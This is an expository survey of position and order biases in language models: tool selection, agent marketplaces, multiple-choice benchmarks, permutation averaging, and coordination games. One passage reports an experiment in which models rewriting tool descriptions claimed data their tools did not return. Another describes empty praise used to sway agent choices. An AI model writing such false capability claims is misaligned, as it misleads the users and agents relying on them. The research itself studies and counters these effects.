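Li and colleagues gave five recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a choice between two email tools that were the same except that one also accepted a "cc" address. When the request didn't mention copying anyone, the models chose the tool listed first between 81% and 100% of the time. When the user asked to copy someone in, all five chose the tool with the "cc" field every time, even when it was listed second.

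Wang (2026) found a similar pattern in *Advertising to Agents*. GPT-5.4 nano picked the first of two tools with identical listings about 86% of the time, but order made no difference when only one tool covered the region or language the user needed. As with judges, the favored position can change from task to task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time in Wang's trials, but in Li and colleagues' tests it always picked the first when two tools for placing orders differed only in name.

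Order can still override a real difference between tools that takes some work to notice. Wang paired a tool that could do the job with one whose limit was too small, such as 5 megabytes for a 300-megabyte file, and added praise to the weaker tool's description. GPT-5.4 nano then chose the capable tool roughly one time in seven when it came first and six times in seven when it came second. Without the praise, it chose the capable tool 84% of the time overall, so order was distorting a preference rather than breaking a tie.

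Some models choose almost entirely by position. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models book hotels that differed in price, star rating and reviews. Five small or older models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, booked the first hotel listed in 88% to 100% of cases. A booking site could sell the first position and so determine nearly all of those models' bookings. The other 23 models' choices depended on the hotels' features, although some still favored one position.

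### Scrambling names and descriptions

Rotating the list controls for position, but it can't explain why a model prefers one service over another. To investigate this, Blankenstein and colleagues altered the listings shown to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo by replacing names with random strings, swapping names between services, and scrambling descriptions. They measured how far the new choices were from the original ones, using the same kind of distance as before.

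Scrambling the descriptions of the tools and their parameters shifted Gemini's choices by 0.45, and scrambling only the most popular tool's description shifted them by 0.42. These large shifts are not evidence of a defect, because avoiding a tool with a garbled description is sensible. Changing only the names had smaller and less consistent effects, which suggests that the models' choices mostly didn't depend on particular names.

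When the services' names and descriptions were gibberish, Gemini's choices became less even, with the distance by service rising from about 0.37 to above 0.42. This looks more like a defect, because a label-blind chooser would have had little reason to favor any service with nearly all the meaning removed. Blankenstein and colleagues attribute the result to leftover habits that people can't easily interpret.

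The parameters may explain part of it, because the researchers left some of the parameters' structure intact. Li and colleagues changed one part of a listing at a time and found that changing the parameters had the largest and most consistent effect. Blankenstein and colleagues had found that parameters mattered least, but they scrambled only the descriptions of the parameters, while Li and colleagues changed the names and structure.

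One of these changes shows how hard it can be to tell whether a name is only a label or also carries information about the tool. When Li and colleagues renamed an email tool's "to" field "recipient_id", the models chose that tool over an otherwise identical one only 1% to 10% of the time. With "receiver" instead, they chose it 35% to 51% of the time. Both names were new, so novelty can't explain the difference. "Recipient_id" suggests that the tool requires an account number, which the user hadn't supplied. The drop disappeared once both tools had the same written explanation of the field. The models' choices apparently reflected a reasonable inference about what the field should contain, which the explanation made unnecessary.

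Training can also make a model more likely to choose a particular name. Blankenstein and colleagues further trained a small Qwen model on about 3.5 million tokens (words and word fragments) of text about one language-identification service. The model then chose that service 12.8% of the time, up from 0.6% but still below the 20% it would get in an even split.

### When equal shares are the right standard

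Blankenstein and colleagues treat an even split between the five services as ideal. An even split between positions follows if the order of the services doesn't affect the agent's choices, because each service appeared in every position equally often.

The argument is weaker for services, because five weather services with different descriptions aren't interchangeable like the three identical shops. A model that always chose the service with the clearest documentation could satisfy invariance and still score 0.8 by service. The researchers checked that the services could do the same task, but they may still differ in speed, accuracy or price. The distance by service therefore measures how concentrated the choices are, and separate evidence is needed to show that the concentration is unjustified.

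Choosing evenly among tools that differ in quality can work very badly. Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toolflation*, collected ten real tools advertised as providing Amazon data and tested each on 360 questions. The best tool answered 92% of the questions, four tools answered none, and a random choice would succeed 28% of the time. Two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, chose among the tools, which were shown in random order under random code names. When the agents saw the vendors' original descriptions, 89% of their picks were tools that could answer the question.

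Tang and colleagues then let other models rewrite the descriptions over many rounds, solely to get their tools chosen more often. When Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote them, the sellers copied each other and claimed data that their tools didn't return, until the buyers could no longer tell the tools apart by their descriptions. The buyers resorted to choosing by list position, which in a shuffled list amounts to choosing at random, and their success rate dropped to about 30%. The remedy here is honest descriptions, because neither shuffling the list nor using a buyer that ignores order could recover the missing information.

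### What tie-breaking does to providers

When an agent always takes the first of several equivalent tools, the other providers lose out just as equally strong job candidates do, but they lose out again with every request. In one of Blankenstein and colleagues' groups of equivalent services, some received up to ten times as many requests as others, which means up to ten times the revenue under pay-per-request pricing.

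Five of the models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude and Gemini, tended to favor the same services. Their preferences therefore don't cancel out, and a provider that one of them rarely picks can't count on the others for business.

Providers also have a reason to adjust whatever sways an agent between equivalent tools. In Wang's experiments, adding four kinds of empty praise, such as "world-class", to a tool's description raised its share by about 43 percentage points. If every provider does this, the shares return to where they started, but all the providers have paid for copywriting. Wang models this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each provider gains by adding praise whatever the others do. He recommends that tool directories list capabilities in fixed fields, hide sales text from agents and randomize the order. Fixed fields without praise raised GPT-5.4 nano's correct choices on numeric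 limits from 49% to 88% and made it less sensitive to order.

### The first offer to arrive

An agent's choice can also depend on the order in which offers arrive. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, message the businesses' agents, and pay for one of the offers. When three identical businesses appeared in the search results, models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the business in each position about equally often. But every model strongly favored whichever business sent the first proposal, an advantage the researchers put at 10- to 30-fold.

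According to Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* blog post, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first proposal 93.3% of the time, the second never and the third 6.7% of the time. GPT-4o always accepted the first. These percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, so they probably come from only about 15 purchases per model, which makes the exact ratios uncertain. With contractors, GPT-4.1 accepted the first proposal 4.5 times as often as the third (60% versus 13.3%), the smallest advantage that Bansal and colleagues mention.

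Bansal and colleagues think the agents take the first acceptable offer without comparing alternatives. If so, this differs from the order effects described so far, because an agent that buys at once has seen only one offer, while a judge that favors the first answer has seen both answers. The agent may simply stop looking too early, without any bias between the offers it can see.

An agent is sometimes right to stop before all the offers arrive. A plumber who replies quickly is probably available, which matters when a pipe is leaking. An offer may also expire while the agent waits for others. But when software writes the proposals, arrival time may reflect little more than the speed of the seller's computer.

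Suppose three equally good contractors would charge $200, $240 and $280, and their offers arrive in random order. An agent that accepts the first offer pays $240 on average, while one that waits for all three pays $200. Waiting is worthwhile if the delay costs the customer less than $40. If the most expensive contractor buys a faster system and always replies first, the first agent pays $280 every time. Contractors then gain more from replying faster than from doing better work or charging less.

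The habit may also help explain why the agents did worse with more options. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from three to 100, the customers' total benefit, minus the prices they paid, fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. An agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to receive a bad offer early and accept it.

### Staying with the same tool

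An agent's earlier choices can influence its later ones. *Tool Selection Bias Amplifies in Multi-turn User–Agent Interactions*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, finds that in conversations with many turns, a model that has used a tool tends to use it again, even after other exchanges with the user. Sometimes it keeps using the tool when a different one is needed. The paper reports that altering a small fraction of the model's neurons reduces the effect.

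Reusing a tool is often sensible. If an agent has put two items in one shop's basket, it should add the third to the same basket. An identifier from one mapping service may not work in another, and two weather services may disagree about tomorrow's rain. A tool's recent success is also some evidence that it will work again, and people can more easily predict and debug an agent that keeps to one tool. The earlier choice has then made the options different, because one tool now holds the user's basket and the others don't.

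An arbitrary first choice can last a long time. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers? (2026)* points out that code written by a model may depend on one company's services before the developers have decided which company to use. Switching later can be expensive, so the developers may keep using a service that the model picked only because it came first in a list.

An agent should pick at random between equally suitable tools at the start of each task, then keep using the one it picked unless that tool can't do what the user asks. This still treats providers equally. If 1,000 tasks each need 20 calls and five tools are equally suitable, each provider can expect 4,000 calls, the same as if the agent picked again at random for every call.

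### Filtering, then choosing at random

Blankenstein and colleagues propose a remedy that separates judging whether a tool is suitable from choosing between suitable tools:

1. A small model reads the request and the list, and returns every tool that can do the job.
2. A program picks one of these at random, with equal chances.
3. The main model sees only that tool and writes the call.

The test of the filter, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, used 1,000 requests with eight candidate tools each, two to five of them suitable. Of the tools the filter kept, 99.6% were suitable. It kept 89% of the suitable tools and returned exactly the right set for 69% of requests.

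With the remedy in place, the average distance from an even split fell from 0.338 to 0.108 by service, and from 0.422 to 0.079 by position. Some unevenness remains because the filter can also favor some tools over others. When exactly two tools were suitable, it kept both in 54% of cases. In the other 46% it kept only one, so the random draw had no effect. One weather service also stayed underused, perhaps because the main model had trouble calling it even when it was the only tool available.

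Filtering for suitable tools and then choosing among them at random needs an extra model call for each choice. A bigger problem is that this method treats every suitable tool as equally good. Suppose one service gives a correct answer 99% of the time and four others 90% of the time. A filter that checks only whether a tool can do the task keeps all five, and choosing among them at random gives the user a correct answer 91.8% of the time. Random choice protects the user from an agent that is stuck on a bad service, as Blankenstein and colleagues say, but it also prevents the agent from settling on the best one, which leaves providers little reason to be better than adequate.

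The filter also relies on descriptions. It would probably have kept most of the useless tools in Tang and colleagues' market, because they were described as returning everything. A developer who has records of how often each tool succeeds, how long it takes and what it costs can filter on those instead, then choose at random only among the remaining tools that are equally good for the user.

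## Multiple-choice questions and averaging over orders

A multiple-choice test has an answer key, which a developer choosing between tools often lacks, so a researcher can see whether reordering the options changes a model's answer and whether the change is a mistake. Researchers routinely compare models on such tests. One of the best known, MMLU, covers 57 subjects with four options per question. Work on these tests has also produced the most common remedy for order effects, which is to ask the same question with its options in several orders and average the answers.

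### A favorite letter or a favorite position

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) reported that reordering the options could cause accuracy gaps of roughly 13% to 75%, depending on the benchmark. They conjectured that order matters when a model is unsure between its top two or three options. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models on three benchmarks and traced the problem mainly to the option letters. The models gave some letters, such as A, extra probability regardless of which option they labeled.

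Those models are old, and later tests show that the cause varies. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) asked models to pick any one of four meaningless labels, ZK, MP, RV and QT, presented in varying order. A version of Cohere's Command model chose RV in 47 of 48 usable replies, wherever it appeared. Grok 3 chose whichever label came first in all 50 of its replies. Across 711 combinations of model, task and label set, models chose the first option significantly more often than an even split would predict in 266 and significantly less often in 211.

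Changing the labels while keeping the options in the same order also separates the effects of position and label. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal exam questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first of four options 9.2% of the time when the labels were Latin letters, 9.8% when they were Cyrillic and 9.0% when they were digits. An even split would be 25%, so the model avoided the first position with all three kinds of label.

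Removing the option letters doesn't necessarily help. *GYROval* (2026) cites earlier tests in which accuracy fell by 2.1 points on MMLU and 7.0 points on another benchmark when the letters were removed. But Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, had better results with a small model that answers questions about images. When the model answered with a letter, it gave the same answer in every order on 17% of questions. When the researchers instead scored the text of each option, this rose to 46% with the letters shown and 61% without them. Average accuracy also rose, from 40% to 47%.

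Order still changed the answer on 39% of questions, and the position of the right answer can't explain all of these changes. One of the paper's examples asks which cartoon character appears on a clock. The right answer, Mickey Mouse, stays in second place and only the three wrong options move, yet the model switches from Mickey Mouse to Bugs Bunny, whether or not the options are labeled with letters. The model's chance of choosing an option can therefore depend on which options surround it, and this will matter for averaging.

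On these tests too, order effects tend to be smaller in larger models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the right answer to every MMLU question first, then second, and so on, and measured the gap between a model's best and worst scores. With no worked examples in the prompt, the gap was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Five worked examples raised Qwen's gap to 56.9 points. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt lowered it to 5.1. Models that reason at length before answering were almost unaffected by position. But in Chinese, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points even with the step-by-step instruction.

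### Different answers behind the same score

Satla and Nagaraj also gave GPT-4o 50 questions with objective answers, then asked them again with the options in the same order under different labels. It scored 39 out of 50 both times but changed 11 of its answers: five from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong option to another. Some of this was noise, because GPT-4o also changed four answers when they repeated the original prompt. The researchers picked this example after seeing the results, so it isn't typical of all their models, but it shows that a model's score can stay the same even when many of its answers change. When they also tested a version with the options reordered, GPT-4o got only 31 questions right in all three versions.

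*More Choices, Fewer Decisions* (2026) found the same thing on a larger scale. On tasks where the options form a scale, such as ratings, models gave the same answer in two random orders on only 58% to 78% of items, yet randomizing the order changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point.

How much order matters depends heavily on the model and its settings. Satla and Nagaraj ran ten models at temperature zero and found that reordering the options changed 113 of 500 answers, while repeating the same prompt changed 26. In 13 other models, which ran at their default temperature, reordering changed two of 645 answers and repetition changed one. Because the two groups contain different models, the comparison can't show whether temperature caused the difference.

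As with judges, a researcher needs to know both how often reordering changes the answers and which positions the changing answers favor. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) shows how the two are related. The model answers each question once for every rotation of its options (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC), so that each option appears once in every position. The *flip rate* is the share of questions on which the chosen content changes at least once. The *positional skew* is the standard deviation of the letters' shares among the answers to those questions. A common measure of bias, the same standard deviation taken over all the answers, equals the flip rate times the skew.

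This works because a model that picks the same content in every order spreads its answers evenly over the letters, as in the rotated lists of tools, so only questions where its answer changes can make the totals uneven. For example, a model that changes its answer on 40% of questions with a skew of 0.05 gets the same overall score, 0.02, as one that changes its answer on 10% with a skew of 0.20.

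Reasoning before answering can reduce a model's position bias without making its answers much more consistent when the options are reordered. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering MMLU questions. The share of answers that changed when the options were rotated fell only from 55% to 53%, but the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across the four positions of the right answer fell from 5.6 points to 0.8.

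High scores can also hide a position bias. Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, tried every order of the options with four models on five MMLU subjects, and could detect position bias only where accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. The upper limit exists because a model whose answer to a question changes with the order must get at least one of the question's four rotations wrong, so at 98% accuracy this can happen on at most 8% of questions. Tamba concludes that MMLU can't measure position bias in the strongest models, so the failure to detect it there doesn't show that it is absent. A model with a near-perfect score might still follow position on harder questions.

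### Why averaging over orders works

*Permutation averaging* means asking the same question in several orders and averaging the results for each option's content:

p̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ p(x | order g)

Here G is the set of reorderings, |G| is its size, and the sum runs over every reordering g in G. The result is invariant if G is a *group*, which means that it includes leaving the list unchanged, it includes a way to undo each of its reorderings, and doing any two of them in a row gives another reordering in G. The four rotations form a group. For example, rotating by one place and then by two is the same as rotating by three. All 24 orders of four options also form a group, as do the two orders that evaluators use for judges.

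To prove it, let someone rearrange the list by h, one of the reorderings in G, before the evaluator starts. The evaluator then applies every g in G to the rearranged list, so the model sees the orders "h, then g":

1. Each combined reordering belongs to G, because G contains the result of any two of its reorderings.
2. No two of them are the same. If h followed by g gave the same list as h followed by g′, then g and g′ would do the same thing to the rearranged list, which makes them the same reordering.
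3. There are |G| combined reorderings, all different and all in G, so together they are exactly the members of G, each appearing once.

The model has therefore answered the same prompts as before in a different sequence, so the terms in the average are the same, and so is p̄(x). The proof holds for any model, however strong its order effect, but it requires the model's actual probabilities. Estimating them from a few sampled replies still introduces some random variation.

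If the set G of reorderings isn't a group, the average can depend on the starting order. For example, an evaluator who uses only the given order and one rotation will average over ABCD and BCDA when the list arrives as ABCD, but over BCDA and CDAB when it arrives as BCDA.

### Probabilities, log-odds or votes

Evaluators who average over option orders can average several different quantities. Suppose a question has two options, the better one has a log-odds advantage of 0.4 from its content, and whichever option comes first gains 1.0. The better option's log-odds are then 1.4 when it comes first and −0.6 when it comes second.

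| What the evaluator combines | Better option first | Better option second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Log-odds | 1.4 | −0.6 | 0.4, or a probability of 0.60 |
| One verdict per order | Better option | Worse option | Tie |

Without any order effect, the model would choose the better option with probability 0.60. Averaging log-odds gives exactly this value and averaging probabilities comes close, but counting votes shows no preference between the options.

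With more than two options, an evaluator can average the logarithms of the probabilities. If position adds a fixed bonus b to an option's content score c, then

ln p(x | order g) = c(x) + b(position of x in g) − ln Z(g)

where Z(g) is whatever makes the probabilities in that order add up to one. Over a full set of rotations, every option gets each position's bonus once, so the bonuses average out to the same number for all of them. Z(g) is also the same for every option. The differences that remain are differences in content.

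The choice between averaging logarithms, averaging probabilities and counting votes has mattered less in practice. *Bits or permutations?* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) compared the three methods on two small Qwen models and found almost no difference in accuracy. Averaging logarithms generally gave the most stable answers. In a heavily compressed model, the result from four rotations of a list differed from the result from four rotations of its reverse on 27% of questions with logarithms, 31% with probabilities and 33% with votes.

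### What rotations leave unbalanced

The number of possible orders grows very fast. Four options have 24 orders, and ten have 3,628,800. Most evaluators therefore use rotations, because there are only as many rotations as options and together they put every option in every position once.

But rotations keep most neighbors together. In the rotations of ABCD, B comes directly after A in three of the four orders and never directly before it. A comes before B in three orders, and D comes before A in three. The average stays the same only when the starting list is rotated. If someone reverses the list first, the evaluator will use four completely different orders. The 24 orders of four options split into six such sets, which can give six different results.

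This can decide a close question even when position has a simple, fixed effect. Let a model consider X and Y equally good and Z much worse, with weights of 1, 1 and 0.1. The first position multiplies an option's weight by ten, the second by three and the third by one, and each option's probability is its share of the total weight:

| Order | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 76% | 23% | 1% |
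| Z, X, Y | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Y, Z, X | 9% | 88% | 3% |
| Average | 48% | 44% | 8% |

X beats Y because it comes before Y in two of the three rotations. If the list had started as Y, X, Z, the same procedure would have favored Y by the same margin. Counting votes makes the bias worse, because X wins two of the three rotations. Averaging over all six orders gives X and Y 46% each. Averaging logarithms over the three rotations also produces a tie, but only because the position bonus is fixed in this example. It might not produce one when an option's chances depend on its neighbors, as in the Mickey Mouse case.

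Khan and colleagues measured how much order still affects real models' answers after averaging over rotations. Before averaging, the smaller Qwen model gave different answers for the original list and its reverse on 42% of questions, and the larger one on 28% (both percentages are means over the lists' rotations). Averaging over four rotations of each list roughly halved the disagreement, to 19% and 15%.

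When it is practical to run every order, doing so can be more accurate than using only rotations. *Hearing the Order* (2025) found this for voting with models that answer questions about audio. A few random orders take fewer runs than every order and still vary which options are next to each other. In a November 2026 test on images, *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions* (2026), averages over five random orders came within 0.8 points of the accuracy from rotations. Two random orders may be too few. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) reports that averaging two did worse than using one, and recommends at least four. Random orders also don't guarantee that each option appears equally often in each position. With four options, two random orders have a one-in-four chance of putting the same option first.

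### What averaging gains and costs

Hanna and Feng compared rotations with other ways of asking the same 1,140 MMLU questions. For rotations, they took a majority vote over the four answers. One alternative has the model score each option from 0 to 100 without seeing the others. Another has it write an answer without seeing any options and then match that answer to one of them. The table gives the percentage of questions each model got right:

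| Method | Requests per question | GPT-4.1 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 1 | 81.8 | 84.5 | 74.3 | 59.1 |
| Four rotations | 4 | 82.1 | 85.4 | 75.2 | 61.9 |
| One order, with reasoning | 1 | 89.1 | 86.8 | 75.3 | 65.6 |
| Four rotations, with reasoning | 4 | 88.9 | 90.3 | 78.4 | 70.7 |
| Each option scored alone | 4 | 82.5 | 85.9 | 67.5 | 55.9 |
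| Free answer, then matched | 2 | 81.6 | 83.1 | 68.5 | 59.4 |

Rotations alone added between 0.3 and 2.8 points but required four times as many requests. Asking each model to reason before answering helped at least as much as rotations did, and took a single, longer request. Combining the two added several more points for three of the four models. An evaluator with a limited budget should probably prioritize reasoning over rotations.

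Scoring each option alone removes order from the question completely, but accuracy fell by several points for Qwen and Llama. Those two models often gave the top score to more than one option, and for about a fifth of the questions, whether they were right depended on how the researchers broke the tie. The method also fails on options such as "all of the above", which make no sense alone. On the 78 questions with an option of this kind, it did 12 to 23 points worse than asking normally. (Reordering has its own trouble with these questions, because "all of the above" means something else at the top of a list.)

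If a language model matches a free answer to the options, their order can still affect the result, because the model is still given them as a list. When Hanna and Feng instead used software that compares wording and meaning, the answers never changed with the order, but accuracy fell far below that of the method it replaced, to between 37% and 47%.

People who run small models on their own computers can also compress a model by storing each of its learned numbers, or weights, in fewer bits, and use the computing this saves to run more orders. Khan and colleagues found that cutting the weights from 16 bits to 6 did not reduce accuracy. Running two orders with 6-bit weights required the computer to read 78% as much weight data as running one order with 16-bit weights, and scored 4.1 points higher with the smaller Qwen model and 3.2 points higher with the larger.

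Four orders with 4-bit weights used slightly more resources than one order with 16-bit weights and were no more accurate. With 3-bit weights, the models answered at about the level of chance, and averaging couldn't help because they had almost no preference for the right answer left. Extra orders also bring diminishing returns. At full precision, the smaller model gained 3.5 points from its second order and only about 1.8 more from the third and fourth together.

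Averaging helps most when the order effect is strong. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested judges that pick a score from a list of five. Averaging over balanced orders detectably improved their agreement with human ratings in the eight of 12 cases with the strongest position bias. It didn't detectably reduce agreement in any case.

### Subtracting the preference for a letter

Zheng and colleagues proposed PriDe, a method that needs less computation. It estimates a model's preference for each letter and removes it. An evaluator rotates the options for a small sample of questions and estimates how much probability the model gives each letter regardless of which option it labels. For every other question, the evaluator asks the model once, divides each letter's probability by that letter's estimate, and rescales the results to add up to one.

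In the two-option example, a bonus of 1.0 in log-odds multiplies the odds of the letter A by 2.72. When the better option is labeled A, its odds are 4.06 to 1, and dividing by 2.72 gives 1.49 to 1, or a probability of 0.60. When it is labeled B, its odds are 0.55 to 1, and multiplying by 2.72 gives 1.49 to 1 again. For a test of 1,000 four-option questions with a 5% sample, PriDe requires 1,150 requests, compared with 4,000 for full rotations.

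The method needs the model's probabilities, which companies that offer models over the internet rarely reveal, as *GYROval* notes. It also assumes that the preference is about the same for every question. Ok and colleagues in effect tested this assumption by comparing such a correction with a method that asks each question in one order and its reverse, then multiplies each option's two probabilities. Both methods roughly halved how much accuracy depended on the letter of the right answer. But the two-order method reduced the number of questions on which answers changed by about a third, while the correction left it almost the same.

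If every question had the same letter bonus, subtracting it would have stopped most of those changes. It seems that a large part of the order effect varies from question to question, and that a single correction can remove the overall lean without making individual answers much more stable. Applying the correction before combining the orders reduced both the lean and the changes.

### Stopping early when orders agree

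An evaluator can also save requests by stopping once the answer seems settled. In a vote over four rotations, the fourth can't change the result if the first three agree. Stopping after two matching answers saves more requests but may miss a later disagreement. In the example with X, Y and Z, the first two rotations both favor X, so an evaluator who stopped there would not see that the third favors Y.

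Agreement between orders helps predict whether an answer is right. Khan and colleagues paired right answers with wrong ones from the larger Qwen model. The right answer had more agreement across four orders in 80% of pairs, counting ties as half, compared with 78% for the model's confidence in a single order. For the smaller model with 4-bit weights, the figures were 65% for agreement and 56% for single-order confidence. They didn't test a rule for when to stop, so we don't know how much early stopping would reduce accuracy.

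### Models that give every option the same position

Developers can instead change how the model processes the options. A language model normally assigns each word a number for its position and processes each word using only the words before it. The first option can therefore affect how the model processes the last, but not the reverse. *Set-Based Prompting*, a method published in 2024, changes both features so that the order of the options can't affect the output. According to Hanna and Feng, its effect on accuracy is usually no larger than the variation that reordering causes in an ordinary model.

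Cheng and colleagues applied a similar idea to models that handle images. Every option started from the same position number, and the model processed each option without access to the others. This made answers nearly independent of option order but lowered average accuracy, since the models had learned to read text in sequence. The researchers then trained the modified models to match the original models' probabilities for each question in its original order. On average across their tests, the trained models were about as accurate as majority voting over several orders, or more so, and they needed only one order per question. Small differences between orders can remain because computers round numbers as they add them, so the result can depend on the order of addition.

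These methods need access to the model's internal workings, so a customer who rents a model over the internet can't use them. Blocking the options from each other may also make it harder for a model to compare them directly, which could matter more when the options are long answers than when they are single words.

### Errors that survive in every order

Averaging over orders can't correct a mistake that a model makes in every order, and it can make an answer more consistently wrong. Ok and colleagues found that combining two orders made fewer answers change, partly because some questions now got the same wrong answer each time. They therefore recommend reporting accuracy alongside the flip rate and the skew.

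The wording of the options also stays the same in every order. Models can sometimes identify the right answer to a legal exam question from the wording of the options alone, without reading the question. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* found that models' scores without the question changed by at most about two percentage points when the researchers averaged over the position of the right answer. To fix this, test writers have to rewrite the options. Averaging also doesn't remove a preference for a candidate's name, as with the résumés.

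Averaging over orders removes every preference that comes only from position. Identical offers then have equal chances of being chosen, which is fair to the sellers. But two agents that had to pick the same offer without communicating would lose the shared habit of answering "A", which could have let them match.

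## Two models naming the same city, or different ones

Two people in separate rooms each say "heads" or "tails". If they say the same word, both win a prize, and otherwise neither does. The economist Thomas Schelling described this game in 1960. The prize is the same for either word, so players who ignored the labels could only pick at random and would win half the time. People do much better because most of them say "heads".

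Heads is a *focal point*, an option that stands out to several agents, so they can all choose it without communicating. A focal point doesn't have to be better than the alternatives. Schelling asked students when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York, and the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Station. Favoring "heads" helps two players win if they both do it, whereas always favoring answer A leads a judge to make mistakes.

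### Guessing what the other player will choose

A player can name whatever comes to mind first, and will match anyone who thinks the same way. A more careful player names what is likely to come to the other player's mind. Players can also look for a rule that would lead everyone to the same answer if they are trying to match. Someone separated from a friend in Paris might wait at the Eiffel Tower, even if neither likes it much, because it is the obvious place to look for each other.

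Which city stands out depends on who is playing and what the alternatives are. For *Coordination when there are restricted and unrestricted options* (2017), Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden ran matching games with 100 students at the University of East Anglia, in Norwich. When the students could name any city, the most common answer was London. When they had to choose from Norwich, London, New York, Tokyo and Birmingham, it was Norwich. Two students drawn at random would have matched 42% of the time on the open question and 46% with the list. The researchers shuffled the list separately for each student, so choosing the first city would not have helped students match.

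In 11 of the 16 categories, the students matched more often without a list, although an open question allows many more answers. To find out why, Hargreaves Heap and colleagues had people apply each of seven possible rules, such as naming a favorite or the odd one out, both for themselves and from the other person's point of view. If everyone had used the same rule, any of the seven would have produced more matches with a list. The researchers conclude that people use different rules for lists than for open questions.

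### What players can expect if they ignore labels

Ballestero and colleagues study games with n actions that differ only in their labels. The only neutral strategy gives every action the same probability. A player who uses it matches the other player with probability 1/n and differs with probability (n − 1)/n, whatever the other player does. No strategy can guarantee a higher chance of matching or a higher chance of differing. If the other player also chooses uniformly, every action has the same 1/n chance of matching.

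If one player takes action i with probability p(i) and the other takes it with probability q(i), their *agreement rate*, the probability that they give the same answer, is

p(1)q(1) + p(2)q(2) + … + p(n)q(n)

Suppose two agents each hold half of a file and must store both halves on the same one of five identical servers, labeled A to E. They can't communicate. They might choose uniformly, or they might both favor server A:

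| How each agent chooses | Probability that they match | Probability that they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Each server with probability 0.20 | 5 × 0.20² = 0.20 | 0.80 |
| A with probability 0.80, each other server with 0.05 | 0.80² + 4 × 0.05² = 0.65 | 0.35 |

A shared favorite more than triples the agents' chance of matching. If they had to use different servers, for example to avoid overloading one, the shared favorite would cut their chance of success from 80% to 35%.

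Permutation averaging would remove the gain in matching. Suppose each agent considers the choice five times, with the letters rotated among the servers, and averages its probabilities for each server. Every server is A once and has one of the other letters four times, so its average is (0.80 + 4 × 0.05)/5 = 0.20. The agents now satisfy invariance, but they match only 20% of the time. (Averaging over list positions alone, with each server keeping its letter, would do no harm if the agents favor the letter A rather than first place.)

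When two agents use the same probabilities, their agreement rate is the sum of the squares of those probabilities, which is smallest when all the probabilities are equal. Two identical agents should therefore choose uniformly when they must differ, but doing so gives them the lowest chance of success when they must match. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) extends this to larger groups and proves that agents drawing from one shared distribution can match every time, but that no prompt, model or temperature can make them differ every time.

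### Sixteen models and 301 people

Ballestero and colleagues asked 16 models and 301 people 12 open questions, such as "name any city in the world" or "name any color". The questions listed no options, so option order could not affect the answers. Each person received one of three instructions for all 12 questions: give any valid answer, give the same answer as another participant, or give a different one. People received a $1 fee and could earn a $1 bonus. The models received similar instructions, which referred to another language model instead of another participant and offered an unspecified "reward". Each model answered every question 50 times under each instruction.

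This table shows how often two players gave the same answer:

| Instruction | Two people | Two copies of a model | Two models, averaged over all pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Models were much better than people at matching and much worse at differing. Pairing different models lowered agreement under all three instructions, as the theory predicts for less similar players. This made matching harder but differing a lot easier.

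The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched its own copy 85% of the time when told to match, and only 12% when told to differ. Gemma 3 27B matched its copy 92% of the time when told to match and 93% when told to differ, so the instruction made almost no difference.

Temperature shifts agents between the two abilities. In the example with five servers, suppose that each agent's reply is a single letter and that the probabilities above are those at a temperature of 1:

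| Temperature | Probability of A | Match | Differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 97% | 3% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 65% | 35% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 31% | 69% |

Ballestero and colleagues found the same trade-off when they ran ten of the models at their lowest and highest temperatures. Under every instruction, the models agreed more at low temperatures and less at high ones. Even at the extremes, they matched more often than people when told to match, and differed less often when told to differ.

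### Shared habits or a response to the game

One objection is that this isn't coordination, because two copies of a model that always defaults to Paris will both say "Paris" whatever the instruction.

The data give this some support. Copies of the same model already agreed 58% of the time when they had no reason to match, compared with 72% when they were trying to. Pairs of models that agreed more often when simply answering also tended to agree more often when trying to match. Three of the 16 models matched their copies less often when they tried to. Claude 4 Sonnet's agreement with its copy, for example, fell from 89% to 79%.

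But habit can't explain why the answers changed. Here are the models' most common answers when asked for a positive number:

| Number | Any valid answer | Match |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 37% | 14% |
| 42 | 33% | 5% |
| 5 | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 6% | 79% |

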